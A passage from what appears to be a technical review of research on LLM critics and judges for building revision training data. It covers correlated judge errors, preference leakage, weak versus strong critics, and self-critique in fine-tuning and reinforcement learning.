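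The strongest recent models share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8%, that correlation implies that one of these judges is wrong on about 60% of the pairs that another gets wrong. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 among frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models, so choosing a different provider hardly helped.

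The errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Frontier judges averaged 89% accuracy in the study and open-weight ones 66%. At those accuracies, the formula implies that a small judge is also wrong on about 43% of the pairs a frontier judge gets wrong, compared with about 50% for a second frontier judge at the average correlation of 0.44. The small judge therefore catches slightly more of the frontier judge's errors, but it also disagrees with about a third of the frontier judge's right choices. As a critic, it would need a filter to remove the damage from those mistaken disagreements.

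Even models of different kinds may share blind spots. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two decision models, which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. They took each decision model's most confident errors on rating tasks and checked whether three ordinary language models made the same errors. The language models repeated 96.0% of these errors by TypeSafe's Jev, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

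Some of this overlap may come from the task. If the human raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, every judge would differ from the human ratings in the same way. Shared training material may also contribute, since the Decider's training code used an OpenAI model to label some examples.

### When the critic can see the answer

Two models that choose the same wrong option on a test won't necessarily miss that error as critics. Reading the generator's working may help a critic catch an error the critic would have made itself. A critic may also accept a flawed argument on a problem it would have solved correctly alone. The multiple-choice comparisons can't measure how often either happens.

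Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this more directly. They ran 37 models on nine sets of problems and had models judge whether a given solution was correct. Each verifier saw the problem and the solution in a separate prompt, so the generator's conversation history could not make it lenient. The researchers measured how useful a verifier was by its gain:

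gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the hypothetical case, 80 of the generator's 100 answers are right. If a critic accepts all 80 and 12 of the wrong ones, 87% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 7 points. If it accepts the same 80 but only 4 of the wrong ones, the gain is 15 points.

Verifiers gained most when the solution came from another model family and least when they had written it themselves. Among the post-trained models, better problem-solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Models also accepted each other's errors more often when the text of their solutions was more alike. This is the best evidence here that similarity weakens a check even when the checker can see the work.

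Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, possibly because they had already done this while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. A generator that reasons at length will probably find fewer additional errors in a further self-critique.

Verification helped more in mathematics and logic puzzles than in factual recall. A completed Sudoku is easy to check, but checking an obscure fact takes roughly the same knowledge as stating it. Shared wrong answers on knowledge tests are therefore a better guide to which factual errors a critic will miss than to which calculation errors it will miss.

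Lu and colleagues collected only verdicts of correct or incorrect. They didn't ask the verifiers for critiques that a reviser could use, and they trained no model on the results.

### Using several critics

If one critic has the generator's blind spots, a developer might add more. Several studies of judge panels estimate how much independent information extra judges bring with the formula

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

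where n is the number of judges and ρ is now the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation of 0.39 left about 2.2 effective votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second dataset the best judge won by 84.2% to 77.7%. Shared difficulty, estimated from how far human readers disagreed, explained less than 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

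Panels can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so a new family added more than a new prompt for the same model. Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective votes of six frontier judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, by adding five small open-weight ones. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, against 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

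A blind spot shared by every judge on a panel can pass into a model trained on the panel's verdicts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using judges' verdicts as the reward. Strict judges tended to reject right answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The 750 training questions included only 12 of this type that the model already answered correctly. In one experiment, after the verdict on those 12 was changed from right to wrong, the Llama model refused to answer 90% of questions about former-state capitals that were not in the training data, up from 5%.

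Replacing the single judge with a majority vote of five didn't help. Both models still refused at least 85% of the questions about former-state capitals that they had been able to answer, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers. Isolated mistakes spread far less. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model learned that answer but hardly carried the error over to new questions. The experiment used rewards instead of critiques, but it suggests that a filter's errors do more harm when they concentrate on one kind of question.

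Critiques also combine differently from votes, since a reviser can act on an objection that only one critic raises. In Kohli's main test, the best judge was wrong on 282 of 1,000 items, while all nine judges were wrong on only 51. But all nine were right on only 290, so if the panel had reviewed the correct answer to every item, at least one judge would have objected to it on the other 710. Pooling every objection would catch many more errors but also raise many false alarms, so it requires some way to sort good objections from bad ones.

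*Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes MultiCritique, an early pipeline of this kind. Four models from different families (GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B) each listed the flaws they found in an answer. GPT-4 then sorted the objections by quality, dropped or corrected the faulty ones and merged the rest into one critique. The researchers used these critiques to train a critic with 7 billion parameters, but they didn't train a generator on the revised answers.

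The critic trained on merged critiques scored 5.17 out of 10 for critique quality, against 5.07 for one trained on GPT-4's critiques alone and 4.84 to 5.01 for the other three. When five other models revised mathematics and coding answers using its critiques, 20.9% of the revisions passed, compared with 18.4% for the critic trained on GPT-4's critiques. These gains are small and may not come from mixing families. GPT-4 gave the merged set an extra round of checking, and the researchers didn't compare it with a set that merged four critiques from GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 also graded the critiques, which may have favored critics trained on its own text.

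### When the judge is related to the training data

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied this last problem, in which a judge favours a model trained on data generated by a relative of the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

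Two models judged each student, and one of them had written the student's training data. The researchers calculated the percentage by which this related judge's win rate for the student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under the related judge and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the related judge's rate is 20% above it. The leakage score is the mean of this excess over the two students in a pair.

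With Mistral-7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. Leakage wasn't universal, though. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 it was −0.1%. The researchers then varied the relationship between judge and data for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
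| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers, then given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

This can distort a comparison of critics. Suppose one generator trains on self-critiqued revisions, another trains on revisions guided by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o judges both. The second may score higher partly because it has learned GPT-4o's style. The risk is greatest when the separate critic also writes the revision. If the generator writes its own revisions, less of the critic's phrasing should end up in the training data, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

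For the same reason, their comparison of training methods may not apply to revision pairs. Leakage was 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning and 5.2% with DPO, but in the DPO experiment the large models only chose between existing answers, and the students never trained on text those models had written. In a revision pair, the preferred answer may be the separate model's own writing, so DPO might not reduce leakage as much.

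Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their characteristic style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

A judge can favour answers from its own model family even without such a link through training data. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judge one another's answers. To allow for differences in quality, they compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with the other judges' support for those same answers. The judges from all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. The preference remained when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the answers.

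Judges may prefer answers from their own model family largely because the text is familiar. They gave each token in same-family answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. A judge from a family that supplied neither the generator nor any of the critics would avoid the most obvious bias, but it may still favour whichever trained model resembles it. Comparisons of critics are therefore most trustworthy when they score the trained models with an answer key or unit tests.

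## Can a critic weaker than the generator still help?

Small models' errors overlap less with those of the strongest models, which is useful in a critic, but small models also make far more errors. A weak critic can improve revision data only if it finds flaws in answers it could not have written, and if its correct objections help more than its mistaken ones hurt.

### Is finding a flaw easier than solving the task?

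The 3-SAT puzzle, which Saunders and colleagues used in some of their tests, shows why a weak critic might be enough. The solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition lists three settings, at least one of which must match the solver's answer. Finding values that work for the whole list can be very hard, but to criticise a wrong answer, a model only has to name one condition that fails, and anyone can confirm the failure by checking three variables.

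Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) call verification asymmetry in *Variation in Verification*. But some tasks offer little or no such advantage. In Saunders and colleagues' addition task, a critique had to name a wrong digit and its correct value, which a critic can hardly do without redoing part of the sum.

A critic may not need to locate the error. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a general remark, for example that the answer ignores a condition or that a boundary case needs checking, can be enough to help a stronger model use knowledge it already has. On this view, the critique only has to point the model in a useful direction without misleading it. Tsui's results with the word "Wait" support this for some errors, because the word gives no information about what is wrong.

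The objection to a weak critic is that it will often mislead. It may miss subtle errors and reject correct answers that it can't evaluate. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger generators. They also rejected more of the correct answers on harder problems, and a critic that does this will damage the revision data.

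The effect of a judge's own problem-solving ability depended on how hard the problem was. On easy problems, weak and strong judges did about equally well. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were steadily better judges, and on hard ones, ability helped only above a certain threshold. When the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, a stronger judge, GPT-4o, improved the pool of accepted answers little more than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B did.

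These results also suggest that a critic with fixed weights will become less useful as the generator improves. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of Gemma 2 models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, the gap in accuracy between them shrank by 75.7%, because the weaker model's errors were easier to catch. A generator gets stronger during training, so its errors may become harder to catch. However, Zhou and colleagues collected only verdicts and did not train a generator.

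### What happens when only the critic shrinks

Yang and colleagues measured how much worse revised answers get when the critic is smaller. They used six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion. In each test, they varied the size of the model in one of three roles and used the largest model in the other two. When the critic is also the largest model, all three roles use the same weights, so varying the critic's size directly compares self-critique with critique by weaker models from the same family.

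The table gives the difference between the best and worst scores as the critic or the reviser changes size. The last column shows how much the 0.6-billion-parameter critic raised scores over revision without a critique, averaged over six reviser sizes. The answers being revised came from a fixed Qwen3 generator.

| Task | Critic range, Qwen3 | Reviser range, Qwen3 | Critic range, Gemma 3 | Reviser range, Gemma 3 | Gain from 0.6B critic |
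|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings (% of plans valid) | 9.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 | 10.3 |
| Summarising news (% of key points covered) | 8.0 | 23.4 | 6.3 | 16.8 | 5.2 |
| Logic puzzles (% of cells right) | 3.9 | 13.4 | 5.8 | 17.5 | 7.9 |
| Speeding up programs (% correct and faster) | 4.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 11.1 |
| Filling a gap in a story (GPT-4's score) | 0.56 | 5.61 | 0.63 | 4.36 | 4.0 |

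The critic's size mattered less than the reviser's on every task and in both families, and it also mattered less than the generator's. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that performance is largely insensitive to the critic's size is true only in comparison with the other roles. On news summaries, the choice among critics changed scores by up to 8 points, while using the smallest critic instead of none added about 5. For logic puzzles and programs, the smallest critic seems to provide most of the available benefit.

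The comparison with no critique shows that the gain didn't come only from a second attempt, but not how much of it depended on the content of each critique. The critics' prompts contained instructions and worked examples for each task, so even a poor critique might have helped the reviser by repeating the rules. Controls like those of Kim and colleagues would have helped separate these effects.

To see why size mattered so little, Yang and colleagues hand-scored samples of critiques from the smallest and largest Qwen3 critics on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the critique wasn't misleading, even if it missed something. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the small critic's critiques and 70% of the large critic's scored at least 3, so self-critique by a model more than 50 times larger was only slightly less likely to mislead.

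The larger critic's main advantage was finding more errors. One meeting plan gave Ronald 60 minutes when he needed 75, and started Nancy's meeting at 10:50 when she wasn't free until 11:15. The small critic flagged only the first problem, while the large one flagged both. But the extra findings often made little difference to the final score, which suggests that the revisions didn't always address them.

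Kim and colleagues found an even smaller difference on 1,000 writing prompts. When Qwen3-32B revised its drafts, using its own critiques instead of Qwen3-8B's raised the score improvement by only 0.017 points out of 10.

### A weak reviser does more harm than a weak critic

Yang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of task and Qwen3 reviser size. In 12 of them, the revised answers scored worse than the originals. All 12 used revisers with 8 billion parameters or fewer, even though the generator and critic each had 32 billion.

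The researchers examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made an answer worse. In 41, the reviser changed parts of the answer that were already right while trying to follow a critique that wasn't misleading. In the other 9, the small reviser followed bad advice that the 32-billion-parameter reviser ignored. A strong reviser can therefore protect an answer from a bad critique, but these cases don't show how often, because the researchers selected only cases in which the larger reviser had done better.

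A strong generator that revises its own answers can therefore tolerate a weaker critic better than a weak reviser could. But the evidence is narrower than the five tasks suggest. Yang and colleagues left out the hardest meeting plans and logic puzzles because even their largest model struggled with them. They also limited every output to 700 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning, and they did not train any model on the revised answers.

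### A harder test

Jin and colleagues included questions on which a weak critic should have more trouble. Their generator, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, revised its own answers after reading critiques from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about form and wording, accuracy rose from 61.61% to 72.11%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 50.51% to 51.99%.

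A critic weaker than the generator may still help when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A small model can often detect that an answer exceeds a word limit, but finding the fault in an argument about quantum chemistry takes much of the knowledge needed to answer the question.

The researchers also tested models that reason at length, on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Qwen3-8B improved from 71.67% to 75% with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40% of the problems itself. The result is encouraging, but the improvement is only two problems.

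The critic may account for less of the IFEval gain than it seems. The experiment didn't test revision without a critique, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the critic's advice and how much from a second look. Jin and colleagues did test critiques that didn't belong to the answer being revised. They took one critique from a set of 16 attempts at the same question and used it for all 16 answers. In one condition, they picked the critique at random. In another, they picked one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, if one existed. The table shows how often at least one of the 16 final answers was right.

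| Test | No critique | Critique written for each answer | Random critique, reused | Harmful critique, reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 83.8% | 90.4% | 87.4% | 83.3% |

On IFEval, even the critiques selected as harmful kept most of the improvement. Any critique of an answer to the same question probably draws the reviser's attention back to the instructions, and the reviser then corrects the answer on its own. On GPQA Diamond, the harmful critiques removed the benefit entirely, so the quality of the critiques mattered much more where the critic was weakest.

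The critic's gain on GPQA is also larger over 16 attempts than on a single attempt, at 6.6 points instead of 1.5. Someone who has to use one answer gets only the smaller gain. A developer building training data could benefit from the larger one by using an answer key to pick out the correct revisions. But each question has only a few possible answers, so critiques that just made the model change its answer more often would also raise the chance that at least one of the 16 is correct.

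### Training a model to act as if it had read the critique

Jin and colleagues also trained strong models with weak critics, using a method they call on-policy critique distillation. In each round, the current model writes eight answers to every prompt. The weak critic comments on each answer, and the strong model revises that answer. A critique is kept if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

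The revised answer then plays no further part. Training uses the original answer, y0, and the critique, c, so the result isn't revision data in the usual sense. The strong model acts as its own teacher. As the teacher, it sees the prompt and the critique. As the student, it sees only the prompt. Both versions go through y0 one word at a time, and at each position t they assign probabilities to every word that could come next. Training changes the student's probabilities to bring them closer to the teacher's, which stay fixed during the update:

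loss = average over kept examples of Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y0 before t) ‖ π(· | x, c, y0 before t) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the student's probability for word v and q(v) is the teacher's. The divergence is zero when p(v) equals q(v) for every word.

In the invented pens problem, the generator wrote that 36 minus 7 is 31. Suppose that just before the result, the student gives 31 a probability of 0.7 and 29 a probability of 0.3. The teacher also receives the critique that the subtraction is wrong, so it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, this position adds 0.7 × log 7 + 0.3 × log(1/3), or about 1.03, to the loss, and training shifts probability from 31 to 29. In the part of the answer stating that 3 boxes hold 36 pens, the critique changes the teacher's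 probabilities little, so the loss is close to zero.

This gives the student a more precise signal than a preference between two whole answers. It also suits a weak critic, because the student learns only from the strong model's probabilities and never learns to imitate the critic's text.

In the first training experiment, Phi-4 learned from critiques by a fine-tuned Phi-4-mini. Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.60% to 68.74%. In the second, Qwen3-4B-Base learned from critiques by Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 129 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set. The 4B model's accuracy on 121 other questions from the same source rose from 38.22% to 42.67%.

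Both headline figures come from the best of many checkpoints, chosen by their test scores. This makes little difference for IFEval, since the last of 13 checkpoints scored 68.69%. The effect is much larger for GPQA, where accuracy peaked in the sixth epoch and fell to 39.26% by the end of the tenth, only about one point above the starting model. All ten GPQA checkpoints beat the starting model, averaging about 40.5%, so some improvement is likely, but it is probably closer to 2 points than to the reported 4.5.

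The filter also weakens the case for relying on a weak critic. Jin and colleagues propose the method for tasks where reliable labels are unavailable or too hard for a weak supervisor to provide, yet they decide which critiques to keep by checking whether the revised answer is correct. Without that check, misleading critiques could enter the training set, and such critiques can cancel the benefit of revision, as the GPQA results above show.

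The researchers also didn't train a model on its own critiques. Phi-4 might have gained as much or more from its own critiques, with the same filter and loss. The experiment shows that a strong model can learn something from a weak critic when correct answers are available to check the results, but not that the weak critic was a better choice than self-critique.

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) also used a weaker model in training, but as the reviser. Qwen3-8B learned from revisions written by the weaker Qwen3-8B-Base, and its average accuracy rose by 12.3 points. The critiques used for those revisions contained the correct answers, so the result is little evidence of what a weak critic could find on its own.

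### Weak critics that lowered results

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder as generator and critic on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The critics had no extra training in criticism, but they could see the program's results on test cases. The table shows the relative change in the number of problems solved after one revision. Cells where the generator and critic are the same size show self-critique.

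| Generator | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −33% | +22% | −11% |
| 14B | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32B | 0% | +30% | +50% |

Three of the table's nine cells pair a generator with a less capable critic, and only one of them shows a loss. The 7-billion-parameter critic lowered the 14-billion-parameter generator's score by 9% and left the largest generator's unchanged, while the 14-billion-parameter critic improved the largest generator's score by 30%. Xie and colleagues conclude from the table that critics less capable than their generators typically make results worse, but the worst result, a loss of 33%, came from the smallest model criticising itself.

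Self-critique was still at least as good as a weaker critic in each case. It matched the smaller critic for the 14-billion-parameter generator and beat both weaker critics for the largest generator, where its gain was 50%.

None of these differences is very reliable. The percentages in the three rows are multiples of 1/9, 1/11 and 1/10, so the generators may have solved only about 9, 11 and 10 problems without help. If so, a 9% loss is one problem and a 30% gain is three.

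A larger comparison in the same study shows the effect of a weaker critic more clearly. GPT-4o solved 20.61% of the CodeContests problems on its first attempt, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.88%. Each model then criticised GPT-4o's programs without seeing any test results, and GPT-4o revised them. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Critic for GPT-4o | Repairs | Damage | Solved after revision |
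|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o itself | 2.30% | 1.94% | 20.97% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 3.52% | 3.88% | 20.24% |

The weaker critic led to more repairs than self-critique but also twice as much damage. Self-critique would be the better choice if every revision went into the training set. But if unit tests removed everything except true repairs, the weaker critic would supply about 50% more examples than self-critique. Nobody trained a model on either set, so it is not known whether the extra repairs would make a better generator.

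This pattern didn't hold on every set of problems. On two other programming benchmarks, where the models' first attempts were about equally good, the Qwen critic led to more repairs than self-critique on one and fewer on the other.

Extra training can make a small critic more useful. After Xie and colleagues trained the same Qwen model as a critic, it did raise GPT-4o's CodeContests score. But not every kind of training works. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reports that when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote the first answers, critics trained on the outcomes of revision led to better revisions than using no critique, while critics trained by a rival method led to worse ones.

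### Why a weak critic may still make a poor judge

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) describes a failed attempt which shows that a small model may be worse at scoring than at giving advice. Wang trained a generator to write reasoning traces, the working that leads up to an answer, in the style of Qwen models. A second model learned to tell the generated traces from genuine ones, and its verdicts served as the generator's training signal. Wang calls this second model a critic, but it is a judge, since it writes no critiques.

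Wang first assumed that a smaller model could judge a larger one. Within a few hundred steps, the small judge had learned shortcuts that separated the two kinds of trace. It scored well on examples it hadn't seen, but the generator could learn nothing from its verdicts. Wang then used a judge at least as large as the generator. This is only weak evidence about judges in general, because the paper gives no figures for the failure and the task was to recognise a style of writing, not to find mistakes.

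There is still good reason to expect such a difference. A judge's score directly determines what the generator learns, so a judge that relies on a superficial feature of the text will reward that feature or give no useful guidance. A critique reaches the training set only through the reviser, which can ignore bad advice, and a filter can then reject revisions that make the answer worse. The critic also needs to find only one real flaw to be useful, while a judge has to rate both good and bad answers.

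Criticism is not necessarily the easier skill, as Saunders and colleagues' results on summaries showed. Whether a weak critic helps depends on what happens to its mistakes. Its bad critiques can be harmless if the reviser is strong and an answer key or unit tests check the result. If the weak model also filters the revisions, it may approve ones that its own critiques made worse.

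## Does a stronger critic give better training data than self-critique?

Two experiments come close to a fair test of whether a stronger critic gives better training data than self-critique. Each trained one copy of a generator with its own critiques and another with a separate critic's, and used an answer key to screen the critiques. In both experiments the two copies ended up almost equally good, even though a stronger critic should catch errors that the generator overlooks and give better advice on fixing them. A third experiment did not screen the critiques, and the stronger of two separate critics had a clear lead, but it did not test self-critique.

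### One model, two sources of critiques

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had learned from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The model solved mathematics problems and wrote a long critique of each solution. The researchers checked the critiques against the answer key and kept only those that reached the right answer when the solution was wrong or confirmed the solution when it was right.

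The model then learned to write these critiques when given a problem and a solution. The training text is the critique itself, and there is no reviser. The critiques are still somewhat similar to revision data, because correcting a wrong solution requires working out the right one. In the main test, the trained model solved new problems without critiquing anything.

For the comparison, DeepSeek-R1 supplied the critiques instead. The researchers also trained the 7B model on correct solutions, either its own or DeepSeek-R1's, to see whether critiques improved it more than solutions alone. They tested each version on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

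| Training text | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| Its own solutions | 57.9% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 59.2% | 86.7% |
| Its own critiques | 60.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 60.2% | 90.0% |

The two sources of critiques tied on average accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's critiques led only on the share of problems solved at least once, by a single problem.

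A test this small could easily miss a real difference. Even with the 30 problems held fixed, chance variation across 480 attempts could give each score a standard error of up to 2.3 points, and a second training run might have changed the scores further. The generator had also learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so these two critics probably miss more of the same errors than unrelated models would.

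DeepSeek-R1's critiques looked like better training data when the researchers used the trained models as critics. Each critic corrected solutions from another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had solved 23.3% of the AIME problems. Accuracy rose to 33.3% with the critic trained on its own critiques and to 40.0% with the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's. The first critic fixed four wrong answers and the second fixed six, while each made one right answer wrong. Before any critique training, the 7B model used for both critics had fixed one answer and made two wrong. Nobody trained a model on the corrected answers.

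Both trained critics could solve about 60% of these problems alone, so the solutions they read seem to have held them back. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this effect directly by having a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model continue a 1.7-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions to problems the larger model could usually solve. The larger model's accuracy was 82% when it started from scratch and 29% when it took over near the end of a wrong solution. In those late takeovers, half of its failures repeated the smaller model's wrong answer.

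The larger model was still good at recognising errors. When the researchers asked it to list the mistakes without showing it the right answer, 73% to 81% of the errors it named were real, according to a third model. That share didn't fall at the points where the larger model could no longer finish the solution correctly. The percentage doesn't measure how many errors the model missed, but the result suggests that a strong model is less easily misled when criticising a solution than when continuing one.

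Wang, Song and colleagues tested self-critique on models of three sizes. Training on its own critiques raised the 7B model's average over four benchmarks from 58.5% to 61.7%, while training on its own solutions raised it to 59.1%. Self-critique raised the 14B model's average from 68.1% to 69.8%, but the 1.5B model's only from 42.0% to 42.5%. The smallest model may have had the most to gain from a stronger critic, but the researchers compared self-critique with DeepSeek-R1's critiques only on the 7B model.

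### Critiques without an answer key

Wang, Song and colleagues adapted their method from *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025). In that paper, GPT-4o critiqued 50,000 existing solutions of very mixed quality, mostly to mathematics and science questions, and models learned to write the critiques. Wang, Yue and Chen did not use an answer key to filter the critiques. When they read 50 of them, they found mistakes in about 20%, such as a correct step marked as wrong or an error overlooked.

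The training worked well despite these mistakes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.8% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 50.4% after training on GPT-4o's own solutions, and 57.1% after training on its critiques. With critiques from the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the average was 52.0%. GPT-4o's critiques beat GPT-4o-mini's by 5 to 6.5 points on five of the benchmarks and tied on AIME 2024. This is fairly strong evidence that a better critic produces better training data when the critiques aren't filtered.

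Training on the weaker critic's text also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model solved 91.6% of them. Training on GPT-4o-mini's critiques reduced that to 84.5%, while training on GPT-4o's left it almost unchanged at 90.9%.

The study also compares training on critiques of the model's own solutions with training on critiques of other models' solutions. GPT-4o wrote the critiques in both cases, so this doesn't test self-critique, even though the first kind of data is labelled "self-generated". Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average to 55.1% with critiques of its own solutions and to 57.1% with critiques of other models' solutions. A model can therefore learn at least as much from criticism of other models' mistakes as from criticism of its own.

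Wang, Yue and Chen tried self-critique only when the trained model was answering test questions. At a low sampling temperature, the model solved 78.8% of the problems in the standard MATH benchmark when it answered directly, and 77.9% when it criticised each solution in a separate step and tried again after finding fault, up to eight times. Its critiques sometimes approved clear errors or rejected correct solutions. Nobody trained a model on these self-critiques, so we don't know whether they would have been useful training data after filtering.

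The same GPT-4o critiques made a reasoning model worse. Wang, Song and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on them, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. They attribute the fall to a difference in style, since the critiques are short and the model reasons at length. The critic may also have been too weak. GPT-4o was probably a stronger critic than Qwen2.5-Math-7B would have been, but it was not clearly stronger than this reasoning model, since it solved only 9.3% of AIME 2024 in Wang, Yue and Chen's figures.

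### Revisions inside reinforcement learning

Critique-GRPO, the method in which Qwen3-8B learned from a weaker model's revisions, also allows a comparison between self-critique and GPT-4o. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, built it on a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. In GRPO, the generator writes several answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the variant that Zhang and colleagues started from,

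advantage of an answer = its reward − the average reward of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. If every answer to a question is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from that question.

Critique-GRPO adds revisions to fill this gap. The generator writes seven answers. If all are wrong, a critic comments on each and the generator revises them. The method then adds one revision to the group, choosing a correct one if there is any. If the revision is correct, the average reward across the eight answers is 1/8, so the revision gets an advantage of 7/8 and each original gets −1/8. The generator can then learn from the question.

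The generator wrote the revision while reading a critique, but it has to learn to write it from the question alone. Without the critique, it may find some of the revision's words very improbable. The method therefore multiplies the usual update for each word by

γπ / (π + γ)²

where π is the word's current probability and γ is 0.1. This weight is 0.25 when π is 0.1, its highest value, and about 0.09 when π is 0.9. Training thus concentrates on words that the generator considers unlikely but possible, which tend to be the places where the revision departs from its habits.

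Most of the gain on Qwen2.5-7B-Base came from this weighting. Adding critique-guided revisions and choosing the correct ones raised the average score from 42.66% to 43.95%, and the weighting then raised it to 47.08%.

The table shows average scores after training, over five mathematics benchmarks and three in science and general knowledge. The generator always wrote its own revisions, and the lower rows differ only in what it read before revising.

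| What the generator read | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 53.23% | 32.04% |
| Nothing (reinforcement learning without revisions) | 64.46% | 42.66% |
| A statement that the answer was wrong | 66.03% | 44.62% |
| The same statement and the right answer | 66.29% | 45.30% |
| Self-critique, written with the right answer in view | 68.13% | not tested |
| GPT-4o's critique | 68.26% | 47.08% |
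| Llama 3.1 405B's critique | not tested | 46.79% |
| Critique by DeepCritic-7B, a trained critic | not tested | 47.98% |

On Qwen3-8B, self-critique came within 0.13 points of GPT-4o's critiques. The largest benchmark differences were on AIME 2024, where GPT-4o's critiques led by the equivalent of one problem, and AMC 2023, where self-critique led by the same amount. Both kinds of critique did about 2 points better than the right answer alone, so explaining what went wrong seems to have had some value.

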